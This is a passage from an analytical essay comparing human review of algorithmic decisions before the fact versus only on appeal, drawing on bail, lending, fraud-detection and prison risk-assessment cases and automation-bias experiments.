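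Cohen and colleagues expect appeals to give people a voice, which would increase their trust and sense of control. They imagine a fertility clinic where AI ranks embryos from microscope images. Young patients who can afford another cycle of treatment may be content to let the AI decide, but a woman with few eggs left may badly want an embryologist to look again. A clinic that offers human review on request can satisfy both. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing human involvement at different stages. The loan applicants surveyed by Xia and colleagues at first preferred to have a human involved before the decision.

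Involving a human in the original decision can also make it worse. People are less consistent than algorithms, and biased information about a person can sway them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to overrule at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

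Taken alone, this is also an argument against reviewers, who are just as human. A reviewer needs some advantage that the first employee lacked, and the most likely one is information. Angelova and colleagues found signs that the successful judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm didn't have and overreacted less to striking events. An appeal supplies such facts, but it doesn't give the reviewer the skill to use them.

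Cohen and colleagues also think people can weigh moral considerations more carefully on appeal, so the organisation doesn't have to try to "automate morality". A reviewer can decide that the bank shouldn't hold an illness against Kim without first writing a general rule about illness. But this works only for people who appeal, because the bank has already settled the moral question for everyone else by choosing its data and cut-off.

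The last reason is that some facts are too rare for a statistical model to include. Psychologists call them broken-leg cues, after an example by Paul Meehl in which an algorithm might correctly predict, week after week, that a professor will go to the movies, but have no data showing that the professor has just broken a leg. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, a 2022 paper, similarly argues that people should be able to contest a decision afterwards by claiming to be an exception.

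Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with kidney transplants. An algorithm that ranks transplant candidates may reasonably consider their distance from the donor. But kidneys take unusually long to reach Hawaii from the mainland, and a human reviewer might decide that a patient there deserves a different result.

Hawaii isn't a very good example of a rare fact, because every patient there has the same problem and the people who write the rules can solve it once for all of them. OPTN (2020), the network that sets US transplant policy, records that people raised the situation of urgent patients in Hawaii and Puerto Rico during public comment on a new distance rule for livers. The network then added wider zones for these patients, and none of them had to appeal. *Access for urgent liver candidates in Hawaii and Puerto Rico*, from UNOS, gives the zones as 2,400 nautical miles for Hawaii and 1,100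 for Puerto Rico. The case for a human reviewer is stronger when nobody could have listed the exception in advance.

### Designing the appeal

Cohen and colleagues model their design on American courts, starting with how far a reviewer should defer to the first decision. An appeals court considers some questions afresh but overturns the trial judge on others only for a clear error, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. An organisation could likewise defer to whichever is better at the question in dispute, the human or the algorithm. If the question is whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, the algorithm may be better, in which case a reviewer should change its answer only if it is clearly wrong. If someone claims that the model is unfair or measures the wrong thing, humans should examine the claim afresh.

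Kim's appeal could raise both kinds of question. A reviewer might defer to the model on how likely people with Kim's finances are to repay, but not on whether the bank should count months of illness against an applicant. If the bank told reviewers to look only for clear errors, the reviewers would never consider the second question.

A central team could hear every appeal about one algorithm, building up expertise and treating its past decisions as precedents, as research ethics boards often do informally. American patent appeals similarly all go to one specialised court, whose judges know more science than most. If many hospitals use the same algorithm, an outside body could review appeals from all of them, rather like an auditor. But some models need adjusting to each hospital, and sharing patient data raises legal problems, so Cohen and colleagues also suggest a standard appeals process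 that each hospital would run itself.

Finally, the organisation must decide how easy appealing should be. To protect the savings from automation, it could let reviewers choose which cases to hear, as the US Supreme Court does. It could also charge a fee, make the loser pay, or penalise frivolous appeals. If it worries that only wealthy or confident people will appeal, it could provide free assistants, like public defenders, or even pay people who win. The choice depends largely on whether people can tell that a decision about them was wrong.

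An assistant also needs access to the records. In *Beyond Explanation*, a 2026 study of 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, the main obstacle in 126 (75%) was getting evidence. Only 7% failed mainly because the algorithm was opaque. The study covers disputes that reached the courts, so it leaves out people who gave up earlier. *Beyond Explanation* also warns of appeals without clear criteria for success, and of victories that change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the file.

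### How many wrongful refusals remain

The number of mistakes that appeals correct depends on how many wrongly refused applicants appeal and how often they succeed. Suppose Kim's bank wrongly refuses *W* applicants. If a share *a* of them appeal and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those refusals, appeals correct *W* × *a* × *r* mistakes. An employee who checks refusals before they go out, and catches a share *c* of the mistakes, would correct *W* × *c*. The last column of the table uses *W* = 1,000, *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.3.

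| Where the bank has a human | Wrongful refusals that remain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | W | 1,000 |
| Only on appeal | W(1 − ar) | 860 |
| Only in the original decision | W(1 − c) | 700 |
| At both points, working independently | W(1 − c)(1 − ar) | 602 |

Although the reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes they see and the employee catches only 30%, the bank ends up with more wrongful refusals under appeal only, because 800 of the 1,000 people never appeal. For the two designs to do equally well, ar must equal c, so a would have to rise to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If c were larger than r, appeal only would leave more wrongful refusals even if everyone appealed.

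The actual appeal rate may be lower than 0.2. The Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) cites an analysis in which people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims under Affordable Care Act plans. At a = 0.01, 993 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals would remain. But that analysis counted all denials, and people probably appeal wrongful ones more often.

The bank couldn't easily measure its own *a*, because it would see the 140 successful appeals but not the 860 mistakes that remained. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that successful appeals can give a lower bound on the number of wrongful decisions but not an estimate. The bank could therefore infer from 140 reversals that it had made at least about 140 mistakes, provided the reviewers were right to reverse those decisions on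 the original evidence. Few reversals could mean that the model is good or that few people appeal.

The figure of 602 is also correct only if the employee and the reviewer catch mistakes independently. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in content moderation, an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal. Something similar probably happens at a bank. In the extreme case, the employee catches every mistake that an appeal would have corrected, so review adds nothing and 700 wrongful refusals remain. That is still fewer than the 860 that remain with review alone. Review could fully replace the employee only if appeals would correct everything the employee catches, which can't happen here because the employee catches 300 mistakes and appeals correct 140.

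Each stage may also change how people behave at the other. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that decision makers do better work when they know someone can appeal, which would raise c. But an employee might also relax, trusting the reviewer to find anything they miss. A model does neither, although the bank may improve it if reversals are expensive.

Appeals look much better in this comparison once the bank counts its staff's time. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people, 9,000 of them correctly, and 10% of those 9,000 also appeal. The first-stage employee reads 10,000 files to correct 300 mistakes, about 33 files per correction, while the reviewer reads 1,100 files to correct 140, about 8 per correction.

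The bank could spend some of the savings on making appeals easier. If it raised the appeal rate among wrongly refused applicants to 0.43, and the rate among other refused applicants rose in proportion, reviewers would correct the same 300 mistakes by reading about 2,360 files. That would still be cheaper than checking every refusal, unless an appeal took more than four times as long as a check. This is the strongest case for involving humans only on appeal, but it depends on the bank spending the money to encourage appeals.

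### Errors the first human adds

So far, the employee has only corrected mistakes. If the employee also checks approvals and wrongly refuses 2% of the 8,000 people whom the model had correctly approved, this adds 160 wrongful refusals. Without appeals, the total is then 860, the same as with a human only on appeal. If the employee wrongly refuses 3.75%, this adds 300 wrongful refusals, as many as the employee removes. At any higher rate, applicants as a group would be better off without the employee, whether or not the bank offers appeals.

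The judges in the bail study show that this can happen. The employee's errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI and judges, cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that defendants' race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

The bank could avoid the extra wrongful refusals by showing the employee only the refusals. The employee might then approve some people who can't repay, but someone reviewing an appeal can make that mistake too. A bank therefore has an option between having a human check every decision and waiting for appeals.

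### People who don't appeal

A right of appeal protects groups unequally if they appeal at different rates. Suppose the 1,000 wrongful refusals are split equally between richer and poorer applicants, and 30% of the richer applicants appeal but only 10% of the poorer ones do. With r still at 0.7, 395 richer applicants and 465 poorer ones remain wrongly refused. An employee who caught 30% of the mistakes in each group would leave 350 applicants wrongly refused in each.

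UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports on a study of 51,299 denied claims in the United States. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors' offices, were less likely to contest a denial and less likely to win when they did. Michal Horný, who led the study, suspects that many of these patients can't spend hours on the phone during the working day, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any hour. The data didn't show whether the patient or the doctor's office had contested the claim, so some of the difference may come from clinics with too few staff. If so, free assistants for patients might reduce it less than simpler billing rules would.

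Members of racial and ethnic minorities also contested fewer denials, but they won more often than white patients. The researchers suggest that some may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong. If so, their high success rate is a bad sign, because it means many people with good but less obvious cases never contested their denials.

Property tax appeals in Cook County follow a similar pattern. The county now values homes with a machine-learning model, followed by some review by hand, and owners can appeal to the assessor and then to a separate board. About 13% of owners appeal to the assessor. Liu found that owners of more expensive homes appealed more often and won more often. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less and were less likely to hire someone to represent them.

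Owners of cheaper homes kept the model's benefits after these appeals. In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the tendency to overvalue cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, and the improvement was the same size after appeals as before. Unequal appeals therefore need not make a system much less fair overall. But this is partly because the appeals changed valuations so little, lowering them by an average of about 1.2% across all sales, while the model's average error in Chicago was still 28%.

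### Mistakes that nobody contests

People rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. If the bank lends to someone who can't repay, the borrower won't object until much later, if at all. In Cook County, the board raised a valuation above the assessor's figure for only 0.01% of properties, even though the model valued some neighbourhoods too low. Owners there had no reason to complain, but other owners paid more because the tax is shared out according to value.

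Cohen and colleagues can reply that they would open appeals to anyone affected by a decision. This works best when someone other than the person who benefits can see the mistake. On a social network, the author of a post won't complain that the platform left it up, but other users can report it. In organ allocation, every patient further down the list has a reason to object if the algorithm wrongly favours someone, but they would need to know why that person came first, and medical privacy will usually prevent that. At Kim's bank, nobody else is in a position to challenge a mistaken approval, so the bank would have to check a sample of approvals itself.

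### Harm that comes before the review

Appeals also come too late for some people. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that came close to involving humans only on appeal. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how the system searched for signs of fraud and sent the people it flagged a questionnaire, using an online mailbox that many of them had no reason to check. They had 10 days to answer before the system sent a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that in most cases no human had reviewed anything.

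The lawsuit over Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system began in 2015 and concerned thousands of false accusations (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Those people got their money back, but more than eight years after the suit began.

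Suspending a decision until the appeal is over does not protect everyone. MiDAS waited for the appeal period to end, but this didn't help people who missed the messages. Michigan could have given people clearer notice and more time, or required an employee to confirm each accusation. Only confirmation by an employee would have protected people who still didn't respond.

Suspension also works only for decisions that take something away. A city can hold off collecting a fine, but a bank can't suspend a refusal without lending the money. It could keep Kim's terms open during the review, though the seller of the house might not wait. Delay is even worse with a donated kidney, which has to go to someone within hours. A patient's appeal can change their priority for a later organ but can't recover the one they lost. Appeals can therefore easily come too late in the allocation of scarce medical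 resources, Cohen and colleagues' favourite setting.

### Finding bias by pooling appeals

Reviewing a single appeal may not reveal a fault that would be visible across many. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant that hospitals spent less on them. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

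A doctor who reviewed one Black patient's score might have thought it a little low and moved on. A first-stage employee who works through files one at a time may likewise never notice a pattern. A team that read 500 appeals over such scores could have noticed it, and correcting the scoring would also have helped patients who never appealed. Correcting individual cases can also make outcomes less fair between groups. In a simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues, overseers who changed decisions to match the recorded outcomes raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, but the study's measure of racial imbalance also rose by about a fifth, with a wide margin of error.

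Still, Lyons and colleagues had good reason to prefer audits for finding bias. Patients who don't get extra help may never learn that an algorithm scored them, and the groups that fare worst under a model may appeal least. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score, which required data on people who had never complained. A hospital can run that comparison whether or not it has an appeals process. It could also pool the changes an employee makes at the first stage, if it recorded them.

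### Where the argument holds

Involving humans only on appeal suits content moderation fairly well. The author of a deleted post soon notices the deletion, knows what the post meant and can appeal in a minute. The platform can usually restore the post with little lasting damage, and other users can report posts that it wrongly left up. Having people check millions of removals in advance would cost a great deal. The argument is weaker for a post about tomorrow's election, because the post is worth little by the time a reviewer restores it.

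Involving humans only on appeal also works for routine financial decisions when the customer can see the mistake and the bank can undo it, such as a credit limit based on a mistyped income. Kim's mortgage is a harder case. If the bank gives reasons, hears the appeal within a day or two and keeps the offer open, Kim may lose nothing by waiting. If the review takes three weeks, a human should look at the refusal before it goes out, at least if the bank's employees catch more mistakes than they make.

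The argument mostly fails for fraud accusations, cuts to benefits that people live on, and detention, because the harm begins quickly and many of the people affected would struggle to appeal. The bail judges' poor record is a reason to better select and train the people involved at the first stage, or to limit what they can change, such as by letting them release someone the algorithm would detain but not detain someone it would release. Even with that limit, some of the people they release may commit crimes.

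The fertility clinic avoids much of the trouble with timing because the patient can object before the clinic discards or implants an embryo. Other organisations could copy this by sending a provisional decision and letting people ask for a human before it takes effect. Kim's bank, for example, could warn applicants before refusing them and offer a call with a loan officer. It would then pay for a human only when an applicant wanted one, although applicants who ignored the message would still get no human review.

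## How well humans correct automated decisions

The figures for Kim's bank are based on the assumptions that an employee catches 30% of wrongful refusals and that a reviewer reverses 70% of those that applicants appeal. Real rates are hard to measure because someone has to know which decisions were wrong. Experimenters solve this problem by planting the mistakes themselves.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

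Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 Spanish people to judge three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and they rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

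About half of the participants saw the AI's assessment first, clicked a button to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgement. Similarly, in many public bodies an official receives a score and either accepts or changes it. The other participants gave their own judgement first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or modified it.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
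|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's answer, when it was wrong | 43% | 34% |
| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

When people judged first, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the AI's mistaken answer. This was not detectably better than the 34% accuracy of people who had started with the AI's answer (p = 0.256).

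Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer when they confirmed or modified it. The published counts imply that the others who went wrong, 43% of those who judged first and 46% of those who saw the AI first, answered "medium". A test for automation bias that counted only people who accepted the AI's answer would miss them. An employee at Kim's bank can't answer "medium", and one who feels unsure may well let the model's refusal stand.

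The last row of the table shows the advantage of seeing the AI's advice first. The 35% is lower than the 66% partly because it required two right answers instead of one. Early advice helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong, so the best order depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues tested 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain, on nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers dropped the more ambiguous witness statements so the right answer was clear from the file, and asked people to rate guilt from 0 to 100. When the witness statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer rated guilt at 18 on average, and those who saw it first rated guilt at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and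 71. Wrong advice therefore shifted the average rating by nine or ten points, but not past the midpoint of the scale.

This time, correct advice made no detectable difference. The benefit of judging first again disappeared once people had seen the AI's mistakes. When they confirmed or modified its answers, 31% of the people who had judged first got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

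The participants were lay people doing a paid online task, and their decisions affected no real defendant. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. But in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), people with relevant training, including prison staff, predicted reoffending more accurately than online workers who did the same task.

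Participants also never heard from a defendant, so they were more like an employee checking Kim's file before the refusal goes out than a reviewer reading Kim's objections.

### Changing the wrong recommendations

An employee who often overrules the model isn't necessarily a good check on it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as family background and favourite subject. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first. Everyone earned more for accurate predictions.

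Participants who couldn't adjust the estimate still chose the algorithm over the equally accurate human 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this share by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but the predictions were slightly worse, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust the estimate (p = 0.04).

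Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so rubber-stamping doesn't explain this result. But they chose poorly which ones to change, adjusting 60% of the worst quarter, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates than to the others.

The likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. A teenager who did far better than their background would suggest has an ordinary profile, so the checker cannot tell from it that the estimate is badly off. An employee who reads Kim's file is in the same position if the mistyped income looks plausible.

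The loss of accuracy was small, at about 3%, and specialists might have done better. The result is also consistent with Portela and colleagues' finding that seeing an algorithm's score made people's predictions more accurate. They compared people with and without a score, whereas Sele and Chugunova compared people who could change an algorithm's estimate with the algorithm alone. People using an algorithm can be more accurate than people alone and less accurate than the algorithm alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone is the relevant one for a bank that already has a model and wants to know what an employee adds.

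### Professionals and biased advice

The largest of these experiments on professionals tested whether they would resist discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

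Some professionals decided alone, some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more careful with the system, and they followed the biased one as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair system favoured neither sex, and those who used the biased one favoured men.

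The professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. They ignored much of the useful advice but still absorbed some of the bias. They also favoured their compatriots, so their choices could be unfair even when the system was fair.

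In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A separate reviewer at the same company may also put its interests first.

Expertise seems to weaken automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while most of the nine relied on online workers or on tasks unlike the participants' real work. Experts can still be misled, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, cites a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

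The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An organisation decides how much work a correction takes, so a bank weakens its own check if an employee can confirm Kim's refusal with one click but has to write a page to reverse it. Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings had this flaw, since only a referee who disagreed with the software had to revise the document.

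### A reviewer who knows what came before

Anyone who reviews Kim's case knows that the bank refused the loan, because Kim would not have appealed otherwise. But the bank can hide the model's score until the reviewer has decided, and the experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that it should. They also suggest that the reviewer should not then have to confirm or modify the model's answer, because people abandoned correct judgements at that step.

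The researchers suggest reversing the usual roles. A human would judge the case first, the AI would give a second opinion to catch human mistakes, and a third party, such as an external auditor or a committee, would settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, and it needs more staff than most banks would want to pay for. It also can't hide everything from the reviewer. If Kim disputes the reasons for the refusal in the letter, the reviewer has to read those reasons to understand it.

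If a colleague has already approved the refusal, the reviewer has a second reason to think it was right. How much weight the approval deserves depends on how the colleague reached it. Suppose 80% of the model's refusals are correct. If a colleague who has not seen the model's answer is also right 80% of the time, and also refuses Kim, the chance that the refusal is correct rises to 94%:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

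Now suppose the colleague sees the model's answer first and approves 98% of its correct refusals and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance rises only to 81%:

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81

Both colleagues sign the file in the same way. A reviewer who mistakes the second for the first will think the refusal much more reliable than it is, and may look less closely at what Kim has sent. Human involvement in the original decision can therefore make review less effective, a drawback that the first substitution claim leaves out. The bank could avoid this problem by not telling the reviewer that anyone had approved the refusal.

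None of these experiments measured how a colleague's approval affects a reviewer. Sele and Chugunova found that people made slightly larger changes to an estimate from a person than to one from the algorithm, so a human opinion may influence people less than a machine's. However, that person was a stranger guessing at test scores, and overruling a colleague can be awkward in a way that overruling a stranger is not.

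Researchers could adapt the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) to test whether a colleague's earlier approval affects how many mistakes reviewers correct. In that experiment, military cadets and members of the public identified aircraft, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise their answers. A bank could give its reviewers identical appeals with planted mistakes, tell half the reviewers that a colleague had approved the refusals, and count how many mistakes each group corrected.

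### How often Catalan prison staff disagree with the algorithm

Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff interview inmates about every six months and enter their findings into the program, which returns a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 of the 750 people who work with the tool are validators, who decide whether that level fits the inmate. The result informs decisions about parole and temporary leave.

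Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. Jordi Camps, the head of the prison service's rehabilitation department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

The Catalan figure covers all ratings, right and wrong, and people who check an accurate tool should agree with it most of the time. High agreement therefore does not show that the validators approve almost anything. The figure cannot be compared directly with the 17% of participants who accepted the AI's answer in the first laboratory experiment, because that 17% covers only a case in which the AI was wrong. Prison staff also supply the information that goes into the score, so the score may already reflect their opinion of an inmate.

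How often people disagree with a tool is a poor measure of how useful their disagreements are. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 inmates as high or low risk and gets 100 of them wrong, and officials change 32 ratings. If they change only wrong ratings, 68 mistakes remain. If they choose at random, they correct about 3 mistakes and make about 29 new ones, leaving about 126 mistakes. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants changed 63% of the estimates they saw and made them worse overall.

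A low rate of changes limits how many wrong ratings officials can have corrected. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, compared its ratings with what inmates later did. On the full version of the test for general reoffending, 81% of the people who reoffended had received a low or medium rating, and 6.4% of those who did not reoffend had received a high one. At least 6.4% of all ratings therefore did not match the outcome, whatever the proportion of reoffenders. Officials who change 3.2% of ratings could have corrected at most half of these. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may cover different years and different kinds of risk.

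A mismatch between predicted risk and outcome is not always a mistake that someone could have caught. Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, but a person with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be a much greater risk than most. The figure is also old, and one of RisCanvi's creators told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015.

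Appeals would not have caught the missed reoffenders either, because inmates have no reason to contest a rating that is too low.

Camps also told Planas Bou (2021), in *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede*, that human review lets the service remove any cultural or ethnic bias from the algorithm's predictions. Dribia's audit can't confirm this, because it covered only the algorithm's output. A proper test would compare the ratings, both before and after staff changed them, with what inmates did after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, have assembled part of the data for such a test. Their record of about 17,500 releases shows who went back to prison for a new offence within five years.

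In Catalonia, human involvement has also made review harder to get. Officials rarely depart from RisCanvi's score, but according to AlgorithmWatch, an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal the score because judges consider that the prison administration made the decision.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

After its automated fraud system, MiDAS, failed, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It published a count of mistakes among people who never appealed, which organisations rarely do. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings that the computer made alone and those that it passed to an investigator.

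| Fraud findings | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 4,955 | 92% |
| Not appealed, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |

The 92% comes from a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) and may not cover exactly the same appeals. It includes findings that judges dismissed, modified or sent back as well as those they reversed. The 93% error rate that Carr and many others give for MiDAS is for an earlier batch of just over 20,000 findings that the computer had made alone (Associated Press, 2017).

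The drop in the error rate from 85% to 44% could greatly understate the effect of having an investigator. The table leaves out accusations that an investigator examined and dropped, because they never became fraud findings. Suppose the computer sent investigators 100 accusations, 85 of them wrong, and they dropped 73 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. That would leave 12 wrong accusations and 15 right ones, so the error rate would be 44% (12 out of 27) even though the investigators had caught 86% of the mistakes.

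The real effect could also be zero, because the agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator. If it sent investigators the stronger cases, and only 44% of those were wrong before review, the investigators may have corrected nothing.

Investigators failed to catch about 9,900 wrong findings, so review was still necessary despite this kind of involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among findings with some staff involvement.

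| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant gave new information when the agency made contact | 15% |
| Information had reached the agency after the decision | 7.5% |
| The agency had not overpaid the claimant | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

If someone earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, the agency averaged the wages over all 13 weeks and concluded that the person had worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. Until then, an investigator or a reviewer who followed the agency's rules would have confirmed these findings, so neither safeguard was much use against a bad rule that everyone in the agency had to apply.

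Another 22.5% of the reversals depended on information the agency lacked when it decided. Review is good at finding this kind of mistake, and an investigator could have obtained some of the information by contacting the claimant first. Only the 5% in which the agency had not overpaid anyone look like mistakes that a careful reader might have spotted in the file.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The mistake was accusing them of fraud, and they may still have owed money.

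### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

The people who appeal are not a random sample, so even if reviewers reverse most appealed decisions, most of the other decisions may still be correct.

Spain's system for assessing domestic violence, VioGén, shows the danger of inferring error rates from selected cases. It estimates the risk that a woman's partner will attack her again, and police accept its score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who had died, so that 56% is not the error rate for such scores. Among all women with these scores, the rates of further harm reported later are still worrying, at 14% for low risk and 8% for negligible risk.

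Appeals select cases in a similar way. Let *e* be the share of all refusals that are wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal, and *c* the share of correctly refused applicants who do. If reviewers make no mistakes, the share of appeals that succeed is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

The table applies this to three imaginary banks.

| | Refusals that are wrong (*e*) | Wrongly refused who appeal (*w*) | Correctly refused who appeal (*c*) | Appeals that succeed |
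|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 5% | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| Bank B | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Bank C | 30% | 2% | 10% | 8% |

Bank A makes the fewest mistakes, but its reversal rate is the highest because its customers can tell when it is wrong. Bank C wrongly refuses customers at six times Bank A's rate, but those customers seldom appeal, perhaps because the bank doesn't tell them why it refused them. As a result, Bank C looks excellent if one counts only reversals.

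Appeals alone would have given almost no information about Michigan's error rate. People appealed about 7% of the fraud findings, and judges failed to uphold 92% of those. The overall error rate could have been anywhere from about 7%, if every other finding was right, to about 99%, if every other finding was wrong. The later review of unappealed cases put the overall rate at about 72%. The findings that judges saw were therefore wrong more often than average, but the difference was smaller than one might have guessed.

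By the same figures, appeals corrected fewer than one in ten of the agency's wrongful findings. Reviewers rejected nine out of ten of the findings before them, but that corrected at most about 4,600 errors, and roughly 44,000 other wrongful findings were never appealed.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision maker did a bad job. The agency points out that people who appeal often present new facts at the hearing. An employee who refused Kim because of a plausible but mistyped income made a reasonable decision, even though it was wrong. If reviewers defer too readily to the model, some of the refusals they uphold will also be wrong.

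### How to compare the two stages fairly

Reversal rates alone don't show how well people correct automated decisions, because the rates also depend on how many of the decisions were wrong. Suppose the employee who checks refusals at Kim's bank reverses 3% of them, and the reviewer who hears appeals reverses 60%. If 3% of all refusals are wrong and 60% of the appealed ones are, both people may have done their jobs perfectly, even though the reviewer's rate is 20 times as high.

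To compare the employee's involvement with the reviewer's, the bank would need to know the correct decision in a random sample of cases, including those that nobody appealed. An independent panel could decide these cases again, contacting the applicants and correcting the facts, without knowing what the model, the employee or the reviewer had decided. For each stage, the bank could then count the mistakes people corrected, the correct decisions they changed to wrong ones, the time each correction took and the staff hours it required.

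The bank would also need to choose at random which refusals went to the employee, so that the cases with and without a human check were alike at the start. Everyone could keep the right to appeal. If the bank recorded each decision before and after any appeal, it could measure how well the model did alone and with the employee, and what review added to each. It would then have a score for all four arrangements and could test both substitution claims on the same cases.

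Records from before the appeals would be a slightly inaccurate measure of how a bank without review would perform, because the possibility of an appeal may change how carefully the employee works.

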